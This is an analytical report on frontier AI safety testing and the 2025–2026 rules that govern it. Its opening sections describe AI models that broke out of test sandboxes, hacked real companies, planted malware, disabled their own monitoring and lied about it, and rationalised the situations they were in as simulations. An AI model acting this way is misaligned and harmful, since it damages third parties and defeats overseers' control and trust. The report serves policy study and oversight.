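On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and described, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), three cases in which its Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. In September it added a fourth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

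In all four cases, the models were doing capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside company. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise and attacked it. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malware to a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. An unreleased model broke into another organisation's system but stopped when it realised the target was real.

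Other developers had similar cases. Meta confirmed one such case, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). Google's models entered three companies' systems, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). The UK AI Security Institute also reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in a test where the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

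### What the incidents reveal about the tests

A capture-the-flag score records whether the model found the flag, not what it attacked along the way. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents happened in January, but the company did not discover any of them until late July. Neither of the two affected organisations it had reached by then had noticed the intrusions.

Anthropic's behaviour tests had given no warning of misconduct this severe. None of them included a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signs of whether it was real. The tests were also too imprecise to guide the choice between two versions of Mythos 5. One had been trained with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. The version trained without them did slightly worse on the tests, but the gap was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found that version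 more useful. Anthropic released it and now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake.

The company also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it treated them mainly as an operational failure, partly because the models had written that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model behaved much the same until the evidence was unambiguous. A model's written reasoning is therefore another substitute measure that testers need to check.

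In July Anthropic was somewhat reassured that the unreleased model had stopped on its own. Researchers later replayed that moment many times, and the model stopped in only about 5 or 6 per cent of the replays.

Anthropic has since built simulated versions of the incidents. In the capture-the-flag version, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. The July review had found harmful intrusions in only six of 141,006 real test runs. These results are compatible because the simulation was designed to create dangerous conditions that probably arose in few of the real runs. Neither the simulation nor the review measures how often a model would cause harm in ordinary use.

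The simulations have limits too. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and the models took severely harmful actions only when they had concluded the situation was in some way fake. Recognising a test may therefore make a model look either more or less dangerous than it is.

A second set of simulations measured how often models tried to break out of a restricted computer environment. Mythos 5.1 never did, while the older Sonnet 4.6 tried in 70 per cent of runs. But Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better than Mythos 5.1 in the capture-the-flag version. Across the eight models given both tests, the rank correlation between the results is zero. Eight models are too few to establish much, but a developer could not safely substitute one test for the other.

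### What validation would require

To validate a safety test, researchers would need to record many models' scores before release, count the harm each model later caused, and check whether better scores went with less harm. Prentice's condition also requires that, once a model's score is known, nothing else about how it was built helps to predict the harm.

Comparing test results with actual harm might be feasible for fraud and hacking, which are common enough to supply data. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes malicious operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. If developers published the number of confirmed cases per million conversations, researchers could check whether criminals more often misused the models that red teams had found easier to defeat.

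The counts would need careful interpretation, because a company that looks harder for misuse will find more of it. Criminals may also move to whichever model has the weakest safeguards, so comparing models could overstate how much crime better safeguards would prevent overall. Bengio and colleagues also note that when attacks increase, it is hard to tell whether AI is the reason.

If no model has caused a catastrophe, researchers cannot check whether test scores predict catastrophes, because every model has the same outcome whatever its score. Waiting would help very little. By the rule of three, 100 years of combined use of different models without a catastrophe would still be compatible with a risk of up to 3 per cent per model per year. That bound would also describe past models, while the main concern is about more capable ones.

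Researchers can still test some of the steps between a test score and a catastrophe, as Hong and colleagues did in a laboratory trial with novices. Estimates of the later steps depend on judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters linked a fivefold uplift in a repeat of that trial to a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, a figure that no outbreak data support. Experts and forecasters had predicted that 27 per cent of novices with AI and 12 per cent of those without it would complete the trial's core tasks, well above the actual results.

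There is no validated endpoint for catastrophic AI harm. When a medicine is approved on a surrogate endpoint, a later trial can measure whether patients live longer, but nobody can run an equivalent trial for an AI catastrophe.

### Why the tests are still informative

Some test results are useful without a validated endpoint. A red team that gets dangerous instructions from a model has proved that the safeguards can fail. If skilled testers try hard but cannot get a model to do something that an attack requires, the model probably won't enable a novice to do it either.

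Tests can also give early warning. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that in 2023 models could do hacking tasks suited to someone with less than a year's experience. By 2025 they had begun to complete tasks that usually require ten years or more. Bengio and colleagues report that evidence of real attackers using AI also grew in 2025. Test results and evidence of real use rose together, but this is only weak evidence that one predicts the other.

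Bengio and colleagues accept that tests before release do not reliably predict real-world risk, but they describe how developers have used such tests to decide when to take precautions. In 2025 several companies added safeguards because their tests could no longer rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons. The companies did not need to know the probability of an attack to decide this, because the models had gained abilities whose absence had previously been reassuring.

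As models improve, it becomes harder to show that they are unable to do dangerous tasks. Once a model can do such a task, its developer has to rely on safeguards and the model's good behaviour. Red-teaming or behaviour tests that find no problems are much weaker evidence of safety than a clear inability to do the task.

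## The rules for frontier AI, 2025 to 2026

No test has been shown to predict catastrophic harm from AI, and lawmakers have mostly avoided setting a score that frontier models must achieve. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union instead require developers to write plans for assessing and limiting severe risks, follow those plans and report serious incidents. These are management-based rules with some process-based duties. Meanwhile, the US government has begun to hold back individual models but has not published any rule about when it will do so.

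### California's SB 53

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) recounts. The act took effect on 1 January 2026.

California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies to "frontier developers", defined as those that have trained or started training a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Only large developers can be fined, so a smaller one that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under it.

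SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

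A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it decides whether a model's capabilities are dangerous, what precautions it takes if they are, how it uses outside assessors and how it manages the risks of using models inside the company. It must follow the framework, review it every year and publish reasons for any material change within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

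SB 53 sets no limit on risk and prescribes no test. A developer can comply with a framework that tolerates a good deal of danger, as long as it discloses this and follows the framework. Since the state can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, promising little is legally safest. But publication gives developers a reason to promise more, because anyone can read a framework and complain that it is weak. Massachusetts, by contrast, kept its factories' plans for toxic chemicals confidential.

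### New York and Illinois

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have imposed an outcome-based duty by barring developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version, which the governor signed in March 2026, does not contain the ban. It is much closer to California's law, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that lawmakers also dropped a third-party audit requirement.

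The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still differs from California's law in some ways in its final text. It requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, whereas California asks how the developer "approaches" them. New York also creates an office to run the law within its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Large developers pay the office's costs. They must also file a disclosure statement before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, and renew it every two years. The statement covers ownership and contact details, so filing it is a form of registration rather than a safety licence.

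Illinois followed in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the law's definitions and thresholds closely match those of the other two. Its main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party, which no other state requires, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, according to Carahsoft, a technology supplier.

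The auditor checks whether the developer complied with its own framework, but not whether the framework is adequate. American food inspectors had the same problem with HACCP plans. The developer also chooses and hires the auditor, an arrangement that produced many false pollution readings in Gujarat. A ban on financial interests stops an auditor from owning shares in its client, but presumably leaves it with an incentive to please the client in order to be hired again.

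### Europe's law and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or reach justify it, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model should be exempt.

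The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with these duties. Signatories write a safety framework covering at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They set their own tiers of risk, decide in advance which are acceptable, and agree not to proceed with a model whose risks are unacceptable. They also send the Commission a report on each model and, with some exceptions, have outside evaluators test it. Meta refused to sign in 2025, but the Act's duties still apply to it.

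This approach is also management-based, because the developer decides how much risk is acceptable. But the Commission has stronger powers than any of the three states. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, that is up to $600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in any of those states.

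### The White House accord

In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House that contained four commitments but no deadlines. The deadlines followed in December, as Stan (2026) describes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

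The pledges resemble a management-based rule, but they are voluntary. The companies have to hire their auditors by a certain date, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

| | Starts | Incident reports due | Outside check | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | 15 days | Not required | $1 million per violation |
| New York | January 2027 | 72 hours | Not required | $1 million, then $3 million |
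| Illinois | January 2027 | 72 hours | Yearly audit from January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| European Union | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 2 to 15 days under the Code | Outside evaluators under the Code, with exceptions | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House accord | Signed September 2026 | No deadline | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | None |

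In all three states the deadline shortens to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### A licensing system that officially does not exist

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary review of the most capable models before release. Developers can give the government up to 30 days with a model before they share it with trusted partners, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. A classified benchmarking process determines which models qualify for review. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

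Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. The directive concerned foreign use, but the public lost access to both models until 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, which it said was at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to a licensing system, regardless of what the order says.

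The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article, that outsiders still don't know which models the framework covers. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so both articles reflect one critic's view. The think tank leans left and often opposes the administration, but the dates and OpenAI's own statement support the main point. Companies that have seen the government withdraw a rival's product will probably not treat its next request as optional.

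This power fits none of the three kinds of rule, because a rule tells firms beforehand what they must do. It is also the only American measure known to have delayed or withdrawn a frontier model. It took effect within days, which no state law could have done. But the public doesn't know what evidence led officials to restrict Mythos and Fable, or what changed before they relented, so it can't tell whether the restriction prevented any harm.

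Legal critics object to the method more than the aim. Heath (2026) argues in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the June order rests on broad executive discretion and tries to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. The Center for American Progress accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, but worries that a president could use the same power to reward friends or punish opponents. The framework also leaves a large gap by excluding open models, which anyone can download and run. Axios notes in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the exclusion covers advanced Chinese models such as Kimi K3.

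### What the reporting duties would have missed

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). In July Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam. Police objected to a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026).

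SB 53 was in force throughout, and it probably required a report of neither. It lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

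Nobody is known to have been hurt in either case, and the damage was far below $1 billion. New York uses the same definition, so its 72-hour deadline would have made no difference.

Even if the breach had been reportable, the report would not necessarily have reached Australia. Developers report to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. SB 53 lets officials pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments or the organisation whose system was breached. New York's office may send reports to "other governmental entities", which might include foreign ones.

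Europe's Code would have been more useful if the portal had been European. It gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. A break-in to a government health database would probably qualify, but a false tip that ended up in a spam folder would not.

All of these deadlines start when the developer discovers the incident or has good reason to believe it happened. They can shorten the delay in reporting an incident, but not the delay in discovering it. Anthropic's earliest known intrusion during a hacking test went unnoticed from January to late July, so a 72-hour deadline wouldn't have started for six months. A developer that monitors its agents less closely will also have fewer incidents to report.

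Only the deception part of SB 53's definition covers near misses. In October OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one of the agents falsely denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026). OpenAI said this might be benign over-persistence. Whether California should have received a report depends on whether the behaviour showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the developer makes that judgement first, much as Boeing did when it classified the severity of an MCAS failure.

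A duty to report any unauthorised action on somebody else's system, and to tell the owner, would have covered both cases. American laboratories already have to report a needlestick involving a select agent even if nobody falls ill. Developers run enormous numbers of agents, so trivial reports could easily overwhelm a small state office, and it would need a way to sort them. Even so, receiving too many reports seems better than learning about such cases only when companies choose to disclose them. OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026), which suggests that there is plenty to learn from incidents short of catastrophe.

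### Enforcement so far

No regulator appears to have announced a penalty under any of these laws by early December 2026. Regulators had little opportunity to do so, because the New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force and the European Commission had gained the power to fine model developers only four months earlier.

SB 53 has been in force for 11 months. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual anonymised, aggregated report on the incidents it has reviewed. A report that lists no incidents would be hard to interpret, because the year's best-known incidents probably did not qualify for reporting under the law. The law gives the office no power to inspect a company or test a model. The office can review what developers send, but only the attorney general can sue.

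### Many leading models fall below the threshold

The 10^26 threshold stands in for danger, on the assumption that the most dangerous models take the most computing to train. A common approximation for the first stage of training is

operations ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses at each step and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training text. A model with 500 billion such parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, takes about 6 × 10^25 operations. That is six times the European threshold but only 60 per cent of the American one. The state laws also count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the later stages of training in which a model learns to solve problems and act as an assistant.

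On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high. The figure already includes the later stages of training, according to a clarification on X reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), so counting those stages would not bring the models above 10^26.

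This does not necessarily free Anthropic from SB 53. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained even one model above the threshold, and a commenter on backslashN's post guesses that Mythos and Fable are above it. But most of the law's duties attach to individual frontier models. For a model below the line:

- the published framework does not have to cover it
- the developer does not have to publish a risk summary when releasing it
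- the law "encourages" the developer to report critical safety incidents but does not require it.

Haiku is Anthropic's line of small models, so the false police tip may have fallen outside the law for this reason too. The whistleblower protections are broader because they cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, regardless of training compute, but they apply only to staff whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents.

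The immediate effect may be modest, because large developers already publish safety reports on most of their models. But the law matters most when a company would rather not publish, and companies would now have no duty to do so for many strong models. The law would not apply at all to a developer whose models all stayed below the compute threshold. Outsiders could not easily tell whether they had, since even informed estimates of Anthropic's compute were wrong.

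The problem will probably grow. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will fall below Europe's threshold of 10^25 in about 15 months. The Commission can respond by designating models individually. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definition every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend that the legislature change it.

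Kaplan discusses pretraining loss, a different measure proposed by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight has a loss of ln 8, or about 2.1. Pachocki suggests that developers commit not to go below set levels of loss until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss tracks what a model has learned more directly than compute does, so a limit on loss would still work if algorithms became more efficient. But as Kaplan points out, pretraining loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in how well they hack. Some texts are also easier to predict than others, so a legal limit would need an agreed sample of text.

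A simpler fix is to use separate tests for which companies and which models the law covers. Once a developer is large enough to be regulated, the law could apply to every general-purpose model it releases above a much lower threshold, or to any model that matches the capabilities of one already covered.

### Who will audit the developers

The six companies in the White House accord have to hire auditors before any state has agreed on standards for the work. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the states' plans. One new California law calls for an agency to convene working groups to set standards for auditors, and another bars anyone not on a new register from auditing AI. Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system, which lawmakers might consider in early 2027.

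The coalition, which campaigned for some of these measures, compares AI auditors to the accounting firms that check companies' books. It cites the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, as proof that an auditor stakes its reputation on every client. But a reputation worth billions did not stop Andersen from approving misleading accounts. Accountants also have detailed standards for what correct books look like, whereas the coalition acknowledges that the only generally recognised American framework for AI risk is voluntary. An auditor can check whether a developer follows its own framework without having a view on what a safe model looks like.

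Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams, to verify its safety practices and report incidents. Permanent access would help them detect behaviour that changes when an inspector visits, and several evaluators are harder to pressure than one. But Anthropic would be admitting them voluntarily and could presumably ask them to leave.

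### The case for "trust but verify"

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, gives the fullest defence of California's approach. The report warns that governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, but leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, because they hold most of the expertise, and requires them to disclose evidence that governments can check and use to write better laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, also calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

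Singer and colleagues do not claim that this is enough. They say California needs better ways to evaluate models, more complete information about serious incidents, and a response to AI that automates its own development. Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the subject, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives incident reports. These moves are no reason to dismiss the report, which lists the law's weaknesses.

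Some critics think the states should not regulate frontier AI at all. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork of state AI laws, and the law firm Pillsbury reports that a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override some of them. The complaint about a patchwork is weaker for frontier models, because the three states share most of their definitions. A developer that meets the strictest version of each duty will largely satisfy all three. A single federal law would still be simpler, but overriding the states before Congress has passed a replacement would remove the only published rules the United States has.

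Others think the approach relies too heavily on trust, with too little verification. In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), a British House of Commons committee asked for statutory access and a power to stop, neither of which SB 53 provides. An article in Just Security argues that the federal review of models should be mandatory, but concedes that drug-style approval is an imperfect fit for AI. A drug has a fixed formula, whereas a model's behavior depends on how people adapt it, what they ask it and what it is connected to, and experts disagree about the tests.

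The criticism about verification is more persuasive. A law meant to produce evidence should at least let officials examine it themselves, and giving them access doesn't require agreement on how much risk is acceptable. Stopping a model is harder to write into law because there is no validated test for when to do it. But a government may stop a model anyway, as the events of June show. The Center for American Progress suggests that Congress grant a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Officials would still rely on judgement, but they would have to explain it, and a developer could challenge a bad decision.

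## How the cases compare, and which lessons carry over to frontier AI

Illinois will let AI developers choose their own auditors, as Gujarat once let polluting factories do. Much else in the new AI laws has a precedent in an older field. The table compares those precedents with frontier AI.

| Case | Kind of rule | Measured in place of the harm | Who measured it | How failure came to light | What changed |
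|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food safety plans | Management-based | Temperatures and other limits the plant chose | The plant | Officials reviewed some plans in depth | Officials began a slow review of the rest |
| Chemical plants | Management-based | Hazard analyses, audits and small accidents | The plant | Major accidents were too rare to show it | EPA tightened and loosened its rule repeatedly |
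| Factory pollution in Gujarat | Outcome-based | Emissions on the day of the audit | Auditors the factories chose and paid | Researchers repeated the readings | The state assigned auditors at random |
| Bank capital | Outcome-based, using the bank's own model | Estimated chance that borrowers default | The bank | Researchers compared estimates with defaults | Regulators added backstops |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Outcome-based | Capital left after an imagined crisis | The regulator | Both companies needed a rescue | The government took them over |
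| Silicon Valley Bank | Mixed, enforced by examiners | Weaknesses in management and planning | Examiners | Depositors fled | The Fed told examiners to focus on probable financial harm |
| High-containment laboratories | Process-based, with a biosafety plan | Growth in a sample of treated spores | The laboratory | A recipient found live spores | Laboratories must validate their methods |
| Research on dangerous pathogens | Case-by-case review | Estimated chance of a pandemic | Researchers and reviewers | Experts disputed the estimates | The government banned funding for the riskiest work |
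| Medicines approved early | Outcome-based | Surrogate endpoints, such as tumour shrinkage | The company | Later trials found no benefit | The FDA can insist that the later trial starts first |
| Medicines on sale | Monitoring and follow-up studies | Reported side effects, insurance records | Doctors, patients, companies, insurers | A placebo trial exposed Vioxx | The FDA gained the power to order studies |
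| Aircraft software | Process-based | Completed development checks | The manufacturer, partly on the FAA's behalf | Two aircraft crashed | The FAA must review assumptions about pilots |
| Frontier AI | Management-based | Scores on safety tests | Mainly the developer | Developers searched old test runs | Anthropic built tests from its incidents |

### Patterns and exceptions

Most of these cases are well-documented failures, so they are better evidence of how rules fail than of how often they fail. The National Academies committee found no systematic research on which kind of rule works under which conditions.

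In eight of the twelve cases, the regulated organisation made the measurement or paid the person who did. Where outsiders could check the results, as with German banks and Gujarat's factories, the errors favoured the regulated organisation. But government measurement also failed at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which kept passing a stress test designed by a regulator, and at Silicon Valley Bank, whose examiners were independent of the bank. Independence removes one motive for error, but it doesn't give regulators better data or make them more willing to act.

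Routine inspection rarely exposed a serious failure. Regulators did detect the clots from AstraZeneca's vaccine within weeks, because they knew how many clots to expect without it. And the trial that the FDA had required to test Makena's benefit found none.

In most of the cases, someone had a warning before the harm occurred. Examiners had criticised Silicon Valley Bank's emergency planning, Dugway had recorded earlier mishaps, and a Lion Air crew had struggled with the same fault the day before the first 737 MAX crash. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) distinguishes discovering a risk from acting on it. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are the exception, since their official test gave no warning.

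After a failure, regulators mostly demanded more evidence or added limits. EPA and the Federal Reserve, however, have recently moved to relax their requirements. EPA did so partly because accident data were too sparse to show that its requirement worked.

### How frontier AI differs

Very few companies build frontier models, which makes supervision easier. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that the law can follow frontier development without a huge increase in government capacity. But having so few companies makes it harder to learn from experiments. Researchers in Gujarat could compare hundreds of factories. If a government tried a new rule on three of six AI developers, chosen at random, and the rule had no effect, all three would still have better safety records than the other three one time in 20.

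Frontier AI also changes faster than the evidence about it. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. Confirming that a cancer drug helps patients usually takes years, and an AI developer may replace its model several times in that time. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) says that people disagree more about what an AI test should measure than about a clinical endpoint or an airworthiness standard.

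Some AI models behave differently when they are tested, and the companies that make them may too. Laboratories also cut back their work when inspectors visit, but anthrax spores grow the same way regardless. Surprise visits can help inspectors see how an AI company normally operates, but testers also need tasks that the model can't distinguish from ordinary use.

Whether anyone can recall a dangerous model depends on where it runs. A developer can shut down a model on its own servers faster than an airline can ground a fleet. Once the weights are public, a model resembles an escaped virus more than a faulty medicine, because nobody can retrieve every copy. Users can also retrain it to remove its built-in safeguards, and Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that cloud companies cannot monitor a copy running on somebody's own computer.

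Finally, catastrophic AI harm has no background rate. British regulators could work backwards from a known rate of air accidents to a target for each aircraft system. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that frontier AI lacks the conditions for ordinary risk assessment, because nobody can list all the possible harms, let alone give each a probability. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that no major jurisdiction has decided what failure rate it would accept from high-risk AI. Regulators can estimate a background rate for fraud and hacking, because both were common before AI and leave records.

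### Backstops that ignore the developer's estimate

The leverage ratio limits how much a bank can gain by understating its risk. It works because accountants can add up a bank's exposures without judging how risky they are, and because capital absorbs losses whatever their cause.

AI has no quantity that outsiders can easily measure and that also reliably identifies the leading models. Outsiders struggle to estimate training compute, and many leading models fall below the American compute threshold. AI precautions also tend to address particular dangers. For example, a filter that blocks questions about viruses does not stop an agent from breaking into a company's computers.

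Mehta proposes a measure modelled on risk-weighted assets:

exposure = *C* × *A* × *R*

*C* is the model's effective training compute. *A* is its autonomy and *R* is its reach, each scored from 0 to 1 relative to the most autonomous or most widely used system so far. Higher exposure would trigger stronger precautions. To discourage gaming, Mehta wants standard tables for scoring *A* and *R*, and publication of both the standard result and the developer's own.

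Suppose *C* is 10^26 and the tables give 0.8 for autonomy and 0.5 for reach. The standard exposure is 4 × 10^25. A developer that scored its model's autonomy at 0.4 would report half that, 2 × 10^25. A floor of 72.5 per cent of the standard exposure, like the one for banks, would raise the reported figure to 2.9 × 10^25.

On its own, the multiplication would give a very capable model in a sealed test environment a score close to zero, so Mehta sets a minimum value for reach. That seems wise, since OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment in July 2026.

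The formula still depends on scores that nobody has validated, so a simpler backstop is probably better for now. It would require large developers to take a few precautions with every general-purpose model, whatever its test results. These could include protecting the weights from theft, recording what agents do, and running hacking tests on computers physically disconnected from the internet. For failures that would be widespread and hard to reverse, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also recommends keeping the ability to take over a system, roll it back or shut it down.

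An auditor can check these precautions without deciding how dangerous the model is. Whether they are required should not depend on the developer's own judgement of severity. The rule against single failures was not applied to the 737 MAX because it depended on Boeing's judgement of how severe a failure would be.

### Auditors the developer does not choose or pay

Gujarat's reformed audits depended on independent rechecks, which are only partly possible with AI. A second team can rerun a test, confirm that the company released the version it tested, and read the records of what an AI agent did, but it can't check whether an auditor was right to call the remaining risk of a catastrophe acceptable.

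Rechecking is useful even if only part of an audit can be repeated. If an auditor falsified five of the repeatable results and a second team repeated a random fifth of all such results, as in Gujarat, the team would have a 67 per cent chance of checking at least one falsified result.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms, so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor. People who move between developers and auditors would have to wait before starting the new job. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees American accounting firms, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Findings would lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stopped being true, which is a sensible way to handle how quickly AI changes.

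The proposal describes four levels of assurance, at the highest of which an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible. Several contributors work for organisations that test, audit or insure AI systems and could gain from a larger market for audits.

Brundage and colleagues call only for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) proposes barring evaluators who depend financially on the companies they evaluate. Developers could pay a levy into a common fund, much as New York will charge them for its supervisory office, and the regulator could assign auditors from an accredited list. But there are few qualified auditors, so a developer would soon be assigned the same one again. The regulator should therefore also stop auditors from selling other services to companies they might audit.

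### Protected reports of precursor events

Aviation has the most developed system for learning from near misses. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes how, in the United States, confidential safety reports go to NASA, which collects them for the FAA but doesn't license pilots. European law requires people to report, protects them from punishment and removes identifying details. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites it as proof that reporting can be both mandatory and protected. Neither the duty nor the protection guarantees a full report, as the Lion Air case shows.

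AI agents already produce plenty of precursor events. A pilot usually knows about a near miss, but an agent's intrusion can go unnoticed in a log for months, so a reporting requirement would also have to require monitoring.

Anonymity is also harder to protect with so few companies, because an account of what a particular kind of agent did might identify its developer even without a name. *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that fear of exposing trade secrets can lead to under-reporting, and suggests that standard reports use categories broad enough for each to contain a reasonable number of cases. Investigators need more detail than that, so they should receive a full confidential account while the public sees only the broad categories.

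The reports also have to lead to changes. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends set routines for turning near misses into new tests, revised policies and better guidance for operators. Ansari also concludes from aviation that investigators should be separate from both operators and regulators. An investigator who also wrote the rules might be reluctant to find fault with them.

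A similar reporting scheme for AI could cover any unauthorised action on somebody else's system, and protect companies and staff who report promptly. The protection shouldn't cover concealment or remove the duty to compensate victims.

Few countries have relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The World Internet Conference report assessed 24 countries from public information up to August 2026 and found such arrangements in fewer than 30 per cent of them, or seven at most.

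### Staged release with a date for follow-up

Experience with accelerated approval of medicines supports releasing frontier AI in stages, provided that follow-up studies measure the outcome that matters, have enforced deadlines and can lead to prompt withdrawal.

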